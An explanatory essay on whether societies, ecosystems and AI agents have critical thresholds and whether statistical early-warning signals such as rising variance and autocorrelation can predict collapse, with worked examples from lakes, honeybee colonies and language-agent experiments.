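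Finding a feedback loop isn't enough to show that a threshold exists. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, list this among the lessons of a long dispute over tipping points in ecology. Unresolved disruptions can make new ones worse without creating a threshold, as long as recovery is strong enough to outweigh the effect. Even the lake example is disputed, since Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) concluded that alternative equilibria do not help explain the long-term patterns of chlorophyll-a, a pigment found in algae, in shallow lakes. In a system that has never collapsed, the loop may also never have operated at full strength. For example, the response team's clearing starts to fall only at a load above 1, which a healthy team might never reach.

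**Expert judgement** is available when everything else is missing, which makes it tempting to use for AI. It works best where experts have made many similar judgements and found out which were wrong. Nobody has had that practice with an unprecedented collapse, and experts may agree only because they have read the same papers. An honest estimate may also be too vague to use. One proposed planetary boundary for biodiversity lies between 30% and 90% of the original number of individuals remaining, a range too wide to be of much use for policy, according to *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations*.

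### A sharp breakdown in AI agents

AI is one of the few fields where researchers can cause a breakdown hundreds of times at little cost. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (June 2026), Song and Cai did this with language agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps. They wanted to know whether such agents get gradually worse or suddenly stop working as a task becomes more complicated.

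They built three simulated environments:

- In GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms whose doors may depend on keys and switches.
- In ToolDAG, it runs a series of software tools, some of which need the results of earlier ones.
- In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order.

Song and Cai varied state size, which is how much the agent has to keep track of, such as the number of rooms, containers and objects, and state dependency, which is how many conditions must hold before an action is allowed. The main grid combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, with 100 runs for each of the 16 combinations and a limit of 40 steps. They counted a fall in success as a cliff only if a statistical test showed a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

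In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at a state size of 5 and in none at 20 or above. At 10, success depended on the number of conditions. In GraphNav, both state size and dependency affected success. In ToolDAG, performance broke down earlier, and dependency reduced success even at the smallest size. A finer scan of state size, at the lowest dependency, put the breaking point at about 9.8 for Llama-3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini broke later than GPT-4o, the larger version, although Song and Cai write that stronger models break later. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so these results may be a poor guide to current models.

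At each step in the experiments, the agent also wrote down its picture of the world, and the simulator compared that with the truth. Among failed runs near the cliff that had both a badly wrong picture and an invalid action, the picture went wrong first in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and environment, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. The median gap was two steps, so the agents usually acted sensibly on false beliefs for a short time before they did anything visibly wrong.

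It is less clear whether the cliff is a true threshold. Song and Cai claim a "phase transition" only for the grid they tested. Its state sizes double at each step, so a decline spread over every size from 10 to 20 would look like one sudden drop. The finer scan locates the break more precisely but doesn't show whether it is sudden or gradual, because a smooth curve also crosses any given success rate somewhere. The choice of environment also made a sharp drop more likely. Song and Cai picked StatefulPuzzle for their confirmatory tests partly because success in a pilot had dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency in both models.

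All-or-nothing scoring is another possible cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that pass/fail scores can make smooth changes in ability look like jumps. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and one error ruins it. An agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 67% of the time, while one that gets 95% right succeeds 13% of the time. That fall is large enough to count as a cliff, but it comes from a small change in per-step accuracy and involves no threshold.

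The experiments also can't show whether the change is hard to reverse, because every run starts from scratch. An agent that has just failed with 20 things to track can succeed on its next task with 5. For now, the results are good evidence of a steep limit on what these agents can handle, but not of a critical threshold. A direct test would be to reduce the load halfway through a failing run and see whether the agent corrects its picture of the world or keeps acting on the wrong one.

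### Should we expect thresholds in societies?

One reason to expect such thresholds is that some institutions resemble the response team. A hospital, a court or a bank has limited staff or money for dealing with trouble, and an overload can use up what it needs to recover. Another reason is that institutions depend on one another, as the nodes in Buldyrev and colleagues' networks do.

Larger examples are harder to interpret. Hastings and colleagues treat the sudden mass protests of the Arab Spring in 2010 and 2011 as tipping in a system of 12 countries, where the protests spread but skipped some countries. They also say that rising food prices across the region arguably triggered the transitions, which would mean the transitions partly had a common cause. The suddenness of the protests alone doesn't establish that each country had a critical threshold or where it lay.

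Ecology provides the best evidence against expecting thresholds everywhere, because ecologists have looked for them systematically. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 meta-analyses covering about 4,600 measured effects of environmental change. In 23 of them, the size of the response changed with the strength of the pressure. Only 3 gave statistical evidence of a threshold, according to idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020).

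In their simulations, quite modest random variation was enough to hide thresholds that the researchers had built in, so thresholds might exist in nature and be undetectable. But an undetectable threshold is a poor basis for policy, and Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that safe limits of this kind are unlikely to be quantifiable. Norberg and colleagues, who include Hillebrand, point to many individual studies that did report abrupt shifts, for example in lakes and coral reefs. They also note that journals are more likely to accept a clear example of a new theory than a noisy result that limits it. Social data are usually noisier than data from ecological experiments, so a similar survey of societies would probably find few thresholds whether or not they exist.

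Unlike lakes, societies also have people who can see trouble coming and respond by hiring staff, changing laws or lending money to a failing bank. These responses may prevent a collapse, or only postpone it until the money runs out. And since courts, hospitals and banks have different limits, a society might decline in steps, like the simulated ice sheet, without reaching a point where everything fails at once.

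It seems reasonable to expect critical thresholds in particular institutions whose recovery depends on scarce people or money. The evidence for a single threshold that applies to a whole society is much weaker. Norberg and colleagues explain how misjudging whether a threshold exists would do harm. If policymakers overlook a real one, reducing the pressure later may not restore what was lost. If they assume one that doesn't exist, they may ignore gradual damage below it, or give up because they think collapse is inevitable.

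Hospitals and courts already have unusually busy months, and their records could show whether they clear more or fewer cases in those months. If they clear fewer, their recovery is already failing under load, and it would be a mistake to wait for a more exact estimate of the threshold.

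## Slower recovery as a warning sign

As a team's workload grows, the team clears more work at first, but this increase levels off well before a heavier load makes the team clear less. The backlog then takes longer to return to normal after each busy week. This fall in the recovery rate as a system nears certain kinds of critical threshold is called critical slowing down, and most early-warning indicators are designed to detect it.

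### Why recovery slows near a threshold

The overloaded response team clears 2S/(1 + S²) units of work a month at a load of S. Suppose one bad day pushes its load a small amount x above the stable level. New work keeps arriving at the old rate, so the excess shrinks only if the extra load makes the team clear more. It shrinks at a rate of λx, where λ (lambda) is the extra work the team clears each month for each extra unit of load. At the critical threshold, the team is already clearing as much as it can, so λ is zero and the excess doesn't shrink.

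Small pushes arrive all the time in real systems, so the standard model adds random noise:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here x is the deviation from the stable state, dW stands for a stream of independent random pushes, and σ is their strength. Two measurable quantities follow from the equation:

- The variance is the average squared deviation. In a short time dt, the noise adds σ² dt to it, and the pull back to normal removes 2λ dt times its current value. The two balance at a variance of σ²/(2λ).
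- The autocorrelation is the correlation of the series with itself one step later. Over a step of length Δt, the pull shrinks any deviation by a factor of exp(−λΔt), and the new noise has nothing to do with where the deviation started. The correlation is therefore exp(−λΔt).

As λ falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. For the response team, λ equals c(1 + c), where c = √(1 − n²) and n is the new work per month.

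| New work per month (n) | Recovery rate (λ) | Variance compared with n = 0.6 | Correlation one month later | Shock needed for collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.44 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 0.96 | 0.36 | 4.0 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 8.9 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Most of the rise in the correlation comes near the threshold. The correlation is 0.14 when there is almost no new work. At n = 0.8, four fifths of the way to the threshold, it has risen only 29% of the way from 0.14 to 1, and more than a third of the rise comes after n = 0.96.

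Still, the indicators can show whether a team is this fragile one or the sturdier one that clears 6S/(3 + S), which the load in quiet times does not. As n rises from 0.6 to 0.96, the sturdier team's correlation rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, while the fragile team's rises from 0.24 to 0.70. A monitor could see the difference without knowing either formula. The share of the load that the fragile team clears each month would be easier for a manager to calculate, but it is a weaker guide because it falls by 29% over the same range, while λ falls by 75%.

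### The usual procedure

The most direct test is to time the recovery from a known shock. But Dakos and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that this requires a well-defined shock and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal. Analysts therefore usually look for the two statistical signs in an ordinary record. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) demonstrates the procedure on a simulated resource, such as pasture, under slowly increasing grazing. The resource collapsed at about step 970 of 1,000.

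1. Prepare the series. The researchers kept the data up to the collapse and made sure that the measurements were evenly spaced, with no gaps. Filling gaps with estimates can create correlation that was never there.
2. Remove the trend. In a steadily declining series, neighbouring values are alike even if recovery has not slowed. The researchers subtracted a smoothed version of the series from the original.
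3. Compute the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window. Theirs held 485 points, half the series, and moved forward one step at a time.
4. Measure the rise with Kendall's tau. This compares every pair of windows, counts the pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts those in which it is lower, and divides by the number of pairs. For the values 0.24, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.70, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. In the simulation, the autocorrelation had a tau of 0.94.
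5. Compare with surrogate data. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial series with similar short-term correlations but no approaching threshold, and put each through the same steps. A trend in autocorrelation as strong as the real one turned up in at most 0.1% of them. For the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the figure was about 7%.

The last step is essential because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, so the indicator changes smoothly and can rise for a long time by chance. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020) warns that even a stationary system, whose statistical properties never change, may produce a positive tau. Tau also ignores the size of a rise, so a steady rise from 0.240 to 0.244 would give a tau of 1, the maximum. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), researchers simulated 500 series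 from a stable model and 500 from a collapsing one for each dataset, and the two sets of tau values overlapped extensively.

Several choices along the way can alter the result.

| Choice | How it matters |
|---|---|
| How closely to follow the trend | If the smoothed curve follows the data too closely, subtracting it removes the fluctuations too. In the grazing simulation, this sometimes turned a rise in the standard deviation into a fall. |
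| How to remove the trend | If the response team analysed month-to-month changes in its load, the fourfold rise in variance between n = 0.6 and n = 0.96 would shrink to 1.6-fold. |
| How often to measure | With one count a year, the team's correlation would be practically zero at n = 0.6 and still only 0.01 at n = 0.96. |
| How long to make the window | A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one mixes old conditions with new. |
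| Which surrogates to use | The surrogate model determines how often a strong trend appears by chance. |

Analysts can also search for the settings that give the strongest trend. *Detecting Early-warning signals in Time Series of Visits to Points of Interests* (2020) dated people's response to COVID-19 using the window and smoothing that maximised tau. This may be acceptable for dating a change known to have happened, but in a forecast it would make chance trends look stronger, unless the surrogates went through the same search.

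Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A monthly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time would have a 71% chance of at least one in two years if the tests were independent. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (2026) deals with this by running the whole sequence of tests on each surrogate and recording the highest result. An alarm level set from these highest results limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

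None of this makes up for a short record. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025) write in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* that a reliable estimate of a standard deviation ideally takes 50 or more samples under the same conditions. The response team would need more than four years to collect 50 monthly counts. Even then, the correlations at n = 0.6 and n = 0.8 would each have a standard error of 0.13 to 0.14, about as large as the difference between the two correlations. The rise to 0.70 would probably be detectable, but by then a shock of 0.58 is enough to cause collapse.

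### Where the theory came from and what it requires

Dakos and colleagues' 2024 review traces the idea of slower recovery near a threshold to a 1984 paper by Wissel. Climate researchers began to treat it as a possible warning in about 2004, and ecologists soon followed. In 2009, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Marten Scheffer, Jordi Bascompte and colleagues, brought the work together in *Nature*. The idea appealed to researchers because the same few statistics might give warning in very different systems, from lakes to financial markets, without a detailed model of any of them. The search for the 2024 review found 887 publications on the subject from 2004 to April 2023, compared with 11 from 1960 to 2003.

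The theory applies under fairly strict conditions. The random pushes must fade much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the underlying conditions change (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*).

The requirement that change be slow is harder to meet near the threshold, because recovery takes longer there. The response team's recovery time, 1/λ, is 0.7 months at n = 0.6, 2.8 months at n = 0.96 and 6.2 months at n = 0.99. A rise in new work that is slow relative to a recovery time of 0.7 months may be fast relative to one of 6.2 months.

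Longer-lasting pushes can be mistaken for slower recovery. Suppose each push now takes about a month to fade, so the team's bad weeks start to come in runs. The team's own recovery rate has not changed, but in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for such noise, the correlation at n = 0.6 rises from 0.24 to 0.67, almost the level that independent pushes would produce at n = 0.96.

The noise also has to be small and of constant strength. Doubling σ would quadruple the variance, just as the slowdown from n = 0.6 to n = 0.96 does, but would leave the autocorrelation unchanged, so both measures are worth checking. If the noise is very strong, the system may flicker, or jump back and forth between its two states before settling in the new one. When Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues simulated this, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then fell, because by then the resource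 spent most of its time in the collapsed state.

*Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) examines α-stable noise, which includes rare but enormous pushes. It concludes that under such noise, rising variance and autocorrelation have no theoretical support as warning signs and may produce false alarms. Harms of very unequal size, such as many small data leaks and an occasional huge one, might produce records with this kind of noise.

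The system must also be approaching the right kind of threshold. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, collected models that collapse without the usual signs. In one, three species in a food chain live in six connected patches, and their numbers fluctuate chaotically. A small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator without first changing the variance of the populations. In another, the variance of a prey population falls as predation approaches the fatal level, although the autocorrelation rises.

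### Signals hidden by other variables

Monitoring can miss the warning signs if it tracks the wrong quantity. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of juvenile fish, adult fish and their predators in which the signs appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when random disturbances acted on the juveniles alone.

Perhaps more often, the right quantity is mixed with others. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed an observed series that combines a variable nearing a threshold with a stable one. The variance of the mixture is the sum of the two variances, and only the first variable's variance grows. Suppose the response team's manager follows a score that adds unrelated monthly fluctuations to the load, with ten times the variance the load had at n = 0.6. Between n = 0.6 and n = 0.96, the variance of the score rises by only 27%, while that of the load alone quadruples. The score's correlation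 rises from 0.02 to 0.20.

The signs eventually appear, because the growing part comes to outweigh the stable one, but this may happen too close to the threshold to be useful. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that a monitor who mistakes the mixture for the variable will think the system is further from tipping than it is. They conclude that the absence of a clear signal is not evidence that a system is far from a transition.

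This kind of masking is likely in systems with fast and slow parts. In a hospital, a telephone queue may clear within hours, while a shortage of trained nurses takes months to fix. Daily figures would mostly reflect the queue's quick recoveries, even if the hospital was becoming less able to replace its nurses.

Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, try to separate the recovery rates. The method predicts all the measured variables at the next step from all of them at the present step:

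next state = constant + A × present state + noise

A is a table of how strongly each variable affects itself and every other one. The researchers use it to calculate a recovery rate for each of the system's modes, which are patterns of change that each fade at their own speed. A model that includes both the queue and the nurses could show a slow mode losing stability while a fast one is not. The results can also show whether a system is heading for a fold or for growing oscillations, which affects what happens afterwards.

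Hobden and colleagues tested this on simulated systems with two variables, where A has four entries. With ten variables, A would have 100 entries, and estimating them all would require a longer record. Even with a long enough record, some transitions would be difficult to anticipate. In a singular Hopf bifurcation, a fast and a slow mode combine and start to oscillate only very close to the threshold, so the oscillation gives little warning.

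Even an accurate recovery rate is only indirect evidence of resilience. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) treats recovery and escape as separate questions. In its example, a system's recovery time roughly doubled between two settings, while the distance to the boundary of its stable region halved. Recovery also slows as the boundary gets closer in the response team's model, but a monitor can't assume that this always happens. A system might recover quickly from every small push and still be close enough to a boundary that one large push would move it across.

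### Warning signs across many connected parts

Spatial indicators measure how much similar parts of a system differ from one another at one moment, instead of how much one part varies over time. A monitor without a long record can use them if it has one reading from each of many parts, such as the backlog at every hospital in a country on the same day.

MacLaren and colleagues tested six such indicators in simulations on 35 networks, using models of epidemics, cooperating species, gene activity and a general system with two stable states. The best indicator varied with the model and the kind of pressure, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and skewness (how lopsided the spread of readings is) tended to do best.

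Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, explains much of this inconsistency. The expected variance across the parts is the sum of two terms:

- The structural term comes from lasting differences. A large teaching hospital normally has a longer backlog than a village clinic, even when both are in good health.
- The fluctuation term comes from random deviations around each part's normal level. This is where critical slowing down appears.

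Only the fluctuation term can grow without limit near a threshold. The structural term, which reflects lasting differences, may still rise or fall steeply near a fold. If it makes up most of the total, the total may even fall as the threshold approaches.

Another limitation is that the fluctuation term grows only if the weakening affects some parts more than others. If a fault at a shared supplier adds the same amount to every hospital's backlog, the differences between hospitals don't change. Shared causes are therefore easy to miss, and a monitor would also need to track the average backlog.

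Masuda also finds that the coefficient of variation generally levels off near the threshold, and that skewness has no reliable direction there. These findings may be consistent with the simulations, in which he took part. The simulations scored how consistently an indicator rose over the later half of the approach, and an indicator can rise for most of that stretch before it levels off. Still, a good score on one set of networks is weak grounds for trusting the same indicator on another.

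As one remedy, *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* proposes subtracting each part's normal level before comparing the parts. According to Masuda, this particularly improves variance as a warning sign but does little for skewness. The normal levels have to be recorded while the system is still far from the threshold, which is a reason to start measuring early.

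All these models also use the same kind of measurement for every part. The method could be applied to a country's hospitals or to its banks, but there is no obvious way to calculate a variance across hospital backlogs, bank reserves and public trust.

### Rising signals without a nearby threshold

Both signs can also appear when no threshold is near. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of a model prey population that declines smoothly as predation increases. Its variance and autocorrelation rise during part of the decline, although the model contains no threshold.

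Lopsided dependence between parts can have a similar effect. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, studied systems that mathematicians call non-normal, in which some parts affect others much more than they are affected in return. Their simplest version has two parts, u and v:

- du/dt = −αu + v/κ + noise
- dv/dt = κu − αv + noise

κ (kappa) measures how unequally u and v affect each other. At κ = 1, the effects are equal. At κ = 10, u affects v ten times as strongly as at κ = 1, and v affects u a tenth as strongly. The recovery rates are α − 1 and α + 1 for every κ, so changing κ does not bring the system closer to a bifurcation.

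The indicators still change. With α = 2, raising κ from 1 to 10 increases the variance of v about 13-fold and raises the correlation between v and its value one time unit later from 0.29 to 0.51. Something similar might happen as a hospital comes to rely more on one software supplier. Each small fault at the supplier would disrupt the hospital more, and someone watching the hospital's backlog might wrongly conclude that the hospital was losing its ability to recover.

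Troude and colleagues call such signals false alarms. They are right that no bifurcation is approaching, but the system may still be in danger. Their model is linear, so it returns to normal however far it is pushed. A real hospital may have a tipping load, and a disturbance that has grown several times larger is more likely to push it past that point.

A more recent result suggests that growth in κ matters more than its level. It comes from *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), in which the company IdeaHorizon describes a platform for AI research agents. Over 50 hours, with at least 23 instructions from a human investigator, the agents simulated ten-variable systems with fixed recovery rates and applied the usual test based on Kendall's tau. The test raised an alarm in about 3% of cases when the systems were strongly non-normal but unchanging, and in 94% to 100% when non-normality grew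 over time.

The contrast makes sense, since tau measures a trend and a constant κ produces none. But IdeaHorizon presents the project as an illustration of its platform, not as an evaluation, and other agents on the same platform did most of the checking. In a second project it describes, four rounds of such review missed an inconsistency that reversed the main conclusion, and a human caught it. The proposed mechanism also did not clearly carry over to a nonlinear model of interacting species, where the agents recorded the result as inconclusive. Independent researchers could easily repeat the simulations, and the nonlinear case deserves the most attention because a linear system has no critical threshold to cross.

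## Whether warning signs predict anything

Variance and autocorrelation can rise just as the theory of slower recovery predicts and still be useless as a warning, for instance if they also rise in systems that never collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, therefore make three demands of a warning sign:

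- Plausibility: the system can have a transition before which theory predicts the sign.
- Detectability: the available measurements are long, frequent and accurate enough to show it.
- Predictive value: the sign separates systems that will collapse from those that won't, early enough for someone to act.

They applied all three to honeybee colonies, which can collapse within one or two years when the mite *Varroa destructor* infests them.

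### Can the system have such a transition?

The researchers began with the health of a single bee, using a published network of the factors that affect it. The network gives the direction of each influence but no numbers. In it, immunity suppresses pathogens and pathogens suppress immunity, so a small loss of immunity lets in more pathogens, which weaken immunity further. Every loop between different factors reinforces itself like this, so a bee could have separate healthy and sick states with a threshold between them. But the only reliable way to measure a bee's health is to kill the bee, so nobody can watch its recovery slow down.

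For whole colonies, the researchers analysed three models. The simplest follows H hive bees, which work indoors, and F foragers:

- dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − T
- dF/dt = T − mF
- T = H(α − σF/(H + F))

L is the queen's maximum laying rate, and w is the colony size at which the colony raises half that number. T is the number of hive bees that become foragers each day, and it is lower when the colony already has many foragers. The foragers' death rate, m, is the pressure that slowly increases. With the published settings (L = 2,000, w = 27,000, α = 0.25 and σ = 0.75), the colony dies out once m exceeds about 0.355 a day.

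The second model adds brood and food stores, and the third adds extra deaths among young bees. Both have the same kind of threshold, but other factors can move it. In the third model, losing a fifth of the young bees lowers the threshold from 0.355 to about 0.257, so a forager death rate of 0.3 would kill a colony that could otherwise survive it.

In all three models the threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, where the healthy state shrinks to zero and extinction becomes the stable state. Recovery slows before the threshold, so the usual warning signs should appear. Unlike a fold, this bifurcation causes no sudden jump, so the falling number of bees is also a warning.

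Lakes are the textbook example of sudden transitions, but lake data often don't show a critical transition to predict. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined 18 records, one of plant plankton and one of animal plankton from each of nine lakes. They looked for an abrupt shift over time, a matching abrupt response to environmental conditions, and two distinct typical levels of plankton. Only four records met the criteria for a critical transition. The researchers call even these classifications a best guess, since observations alone can't establish the mechanism.

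In theory, variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which a system can recover from a narrower range of conditions as the transition approaches, but the pull back to normal gets stronger, so recovery speeds up. Without some knowledge of the mechanism, people monitoring a system can't tell whether a rise or a fall signals danger.

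### Can the available data show the signs?

To see whether warning signs were detectable, Proverbio and colleagues added small random disturbances to the simplest colony model. They simulated it at ten forager death rates between 0.25 and 0.35 a day, calculated the variance and autocorrelation at each, and tested whether these rose with the death rate.

With 365 days of data, there was no lasting significant trend at any sampling frequency. In an idealised case with up to 10,000 days of data, trends became significant after about 1,600 days if measurements were less than 100 days apart. The researchers describe this as about four years, but each test used a separate run of that length for every death rate, or about 44 years of data in total. The simulated colonies also had no seasons.

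Slow recovery in the model may be part of the reason. The paper gives recovery rates of 0.078 to 0.056 a day over this range, but its equations and settings imply about 0.013 at the lowest death rate and almost zero at the highest. A rate of 0.013 means a recovery time of about 75 days, so a year contains fewer than five.

In real colonies, counting the bees requires a trained observer to inspect every comb at night, so the researchers instead used the temperature inside the hive, which bees keep near 35 °C in summer. Temperature was a poor substitute. In four of the ten hives, it stayed steady between August and October while the number of bees fell, and in some hives it later dropped while the number held steady or grew. Some sharp changes in the indicators also coincided with work on the sensors. Slow, long-lasting fluctuations, which can look like slower recovery, dominated most of the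 temperature records.

The mites may also have multiplied too quickly. If the stress on a system rises fast, a warning sign can be clear and still leave little time to act. Pavithran and Sujith (2021) measured this in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, using a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing through it and an electrically heated wire mesh inside. When they raised the power in small steps and let the system settle after each, strong pressure oscillations began at about 600 watts. Similar oscillations can damage gas turbines and destroy rocket engines.

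They then raised the voltage continuously at different speeds and measured the pressure 10,000 times a second. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations grew, while variance rose sharply only as they began. The researchers counted the warning time from the moment autocorrelation passed 0.4 to the onset of the oscillations, and found that

warning time ∝ (speed of voltage increase)^−0.76

Doubling the speed therefore cuts the warning time by about 41%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 83%. With a second indicator, the Hurst exponent, warning time fell slightly faster as speed increased (a scaling exponent of −0.84).

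If the warning always came the same number of volts before the onset, the exponent would be −1. The warning time shrinks less than that because faster heating delays the onset. At 120 millivolts a second, the oscillations began about 470 watts past the 600-watt threshold. Part of the warning time may therefore fall after the system crosses the threshold, when an operator would have to reverse the pressure and not just stop increasing it. The exponents are specific to this tube, and the study's computer model gave different ones, but faster heating shortened the warning time in both.

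### Do the signs separate hives that die from hives that live?

The hive data came from an experiment in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies received treatment against mites and five did not, and the two groups stood four kilometres apart so that mites would rarely spread between them. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. All five treated colonies survived the winter, and four of the five infested ones collapsed.

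Proverbio and colleagues removed the seasonal trend, recalculated each indicator as new data arrived, and measured its trend with Kendall's tau. They then calculated the AUC, which is about 0.5 for guessing.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
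| Daily minimum temperature | Not tested | 0.48 |
| Spectral slope (how much slow fluctuations outweigh fast ones) | Not tested | 0.50 |

Mean temperature did best in both datasets, which fits a transition in which the healthy state gradually shrinks. The indicators based on slower recovery did about as well as guessing or worse. In the daily data, variance had an AUC of 0.32, which means it tended to rise more consistently in the healthy hives.

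Ten hives are too few to be sure of any of this, as the researchers acknowledge. If each hive had one score and the scores were random, the AUC would have a standard error of about 0.19. All eight values in the table are within 0.19 of 0.5, so the results don't establish that mean temperature predicts collapse or that variance fails to. Because every colony that collapsed was infested, an indicator that only detected mites might also have scored well.

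For mean temperature, the best indicator, the researchers chose the alarm level that best balanced catching collapses against avoiding false alarms. With daily data, the alarm missed two of the four colonies that died and sounded in all six that survived. With 20-minute readings, it sounded in all ten colonies.

Each hive's temperature pattern clearly changed on a particular date, usually in October. The researchers see some sign that alarms tended to come closer to that date in healthy colonies than in infested ones. With the 20-minute readings, however, the difference was only four days, with the median alarm coming 19 days before the change in healthy hives and 23 days before it in infested ones. The study could not measure lead time before collapse, because nobody knew exactly when the colonies died.

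Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert could still be worth having if it came a month early and allowed preventive action. That is reasonable if the action takes little effort, such as checking for mites. But the alarm has to sound at least somewhat more often in colonies that need help than in those that don't. If it sounds in every hive, it is no more useful than a calendar reminder to check all the hives in September.

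### The prosecutor's fallacy

Before 2012, many tests of warning signs used only systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this practice to a mistake in a criminal trial. A mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description the victim gave, and the lower courts convicted a man who matched it. But the prosecution had picked him because he matched, and in a city of millions several innocent people might match too. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

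The argument about warning signs runs as follows:

1. A monitor wants to know how likely it is that a system is approaching a threshold, given that the sign has appeared.
2. A test on past collapses measures something else, namely how often the sign appeared, given that the system collapsed.
3. Some systems collapse by chance, through an unlucky run of disturbances, without any approach to a threshold. This may be very rare in any one system, but someone who searches the historical record for collapses will pick out the cases where it happened.
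4. An unlucky run pushes the system repeatedly in one direction. Neighbouring measurements are then more alike and further from normal than usual, so autocorrelation and variance rise.
5. The test therefore counts some chance collapses as successful detections of an approaching threshold, and the indicator looks better than it is.

Boettiger and Hastings checked the last two steps with a simulated population that recovers from moderate losses but dies out if it falls below a critical size. They held birth and death rates constant, so no threshold was approaching, but the population still died out by chance in 266 runs. (The paper gives the total number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 20,000 in another.) For each of these 266 runs, they calculated the trends in variance and autocorrelation over the 500 measurements before the collapse, ending while the population was still above the critical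 size.

Many of these trends were significantly stronger than those in identical populations that had not collapsed, although nothing about the system had changed. The same effect appeared in a second model, in which the population could survive in either of two states instead of either surviving or going extinct.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were wrong, even though all 266 populations did die out. They say collapse was still unlikely at the time of the warning because the population was still being pulled strongly back to normal. Other populations could drift just as far and recover, but a study of collapses would leave them out. Cutting off the record before the final drift would remove the bias, but only someone who already knew the system well would know where to cut. Cutting early could also remove the real signal in a system that was approaching a threshold.

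Boettiger and Hastings also fitted each record to a specific model of a system approaching a fold. The estimated approach did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases, so this method raised no false alarms here. It looks for a particular pattern rather than any rise, but they warn that the bias may still affect it.

Many tests of warning signs on historical cases can be criticized for looking only at systems that went on to change. For example, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* cites sediment showing that a lake flickered between clear and murky water for years before it turned murky for good, and calls this a robust early warning. The flickering may have been a warning, but one lake that turned murky can't show how many others flickered and stayed clear.

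### The record in laboratories, lakes and epidemics

Experiments avoid the fallacy because researchers can follow every copy of a system, including those that survive. Boettiger and colleagues describe several experiments that found warning signs. Yeast populations recovered more slowly when researchers reduced them to near the density below which they would die out, as did cyanobacteria (microbes that live on light) as they neared collapse. When researchers cut the food supply of *Daphnia* (water fleas) until the population could no longer sustain itself, the usual indicators rose before the collapse. Researchers also found warning signs when they added predatory fish to a lake in Wisconsin, using a neighbouring lake as a control.

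In each case, the researchers had good reason to expect a threshold and pushed the system towards it themselves. These experiments are good evidence that slowing down occurs in living systems and can be measured, but they don't show how often a rising indicator in an unfamiliar system means that a threshold is near.

O'Brien and colleagues tested that more directly on their lake data, using 44 time series from before a critical transition and 242 from systems without one. They removed trends and seasonal patterns with the methods that best predicted the transitions, which gave the indicators an advantage.

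| Method | Chance of a correct classification, monthly data | Chance of a correct classification, yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several species combined, expanding window | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| One series at a time, expanding window | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| One series at a time, moving window (the classic method) | Close to 0.5 | 0.29 |

Even the best result, 0.71, had a 95% credible interval from 0.47 to 0.87, so it may be no better than chance. A machine-learning model trained to recognise approaching transitions did no better overall. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the stable series, a weakness that a test on collapsing lakes alone would not have revealed. With rescaled input data, the model detected only 12% of the transitions but correctly identified 77% of the stable series.

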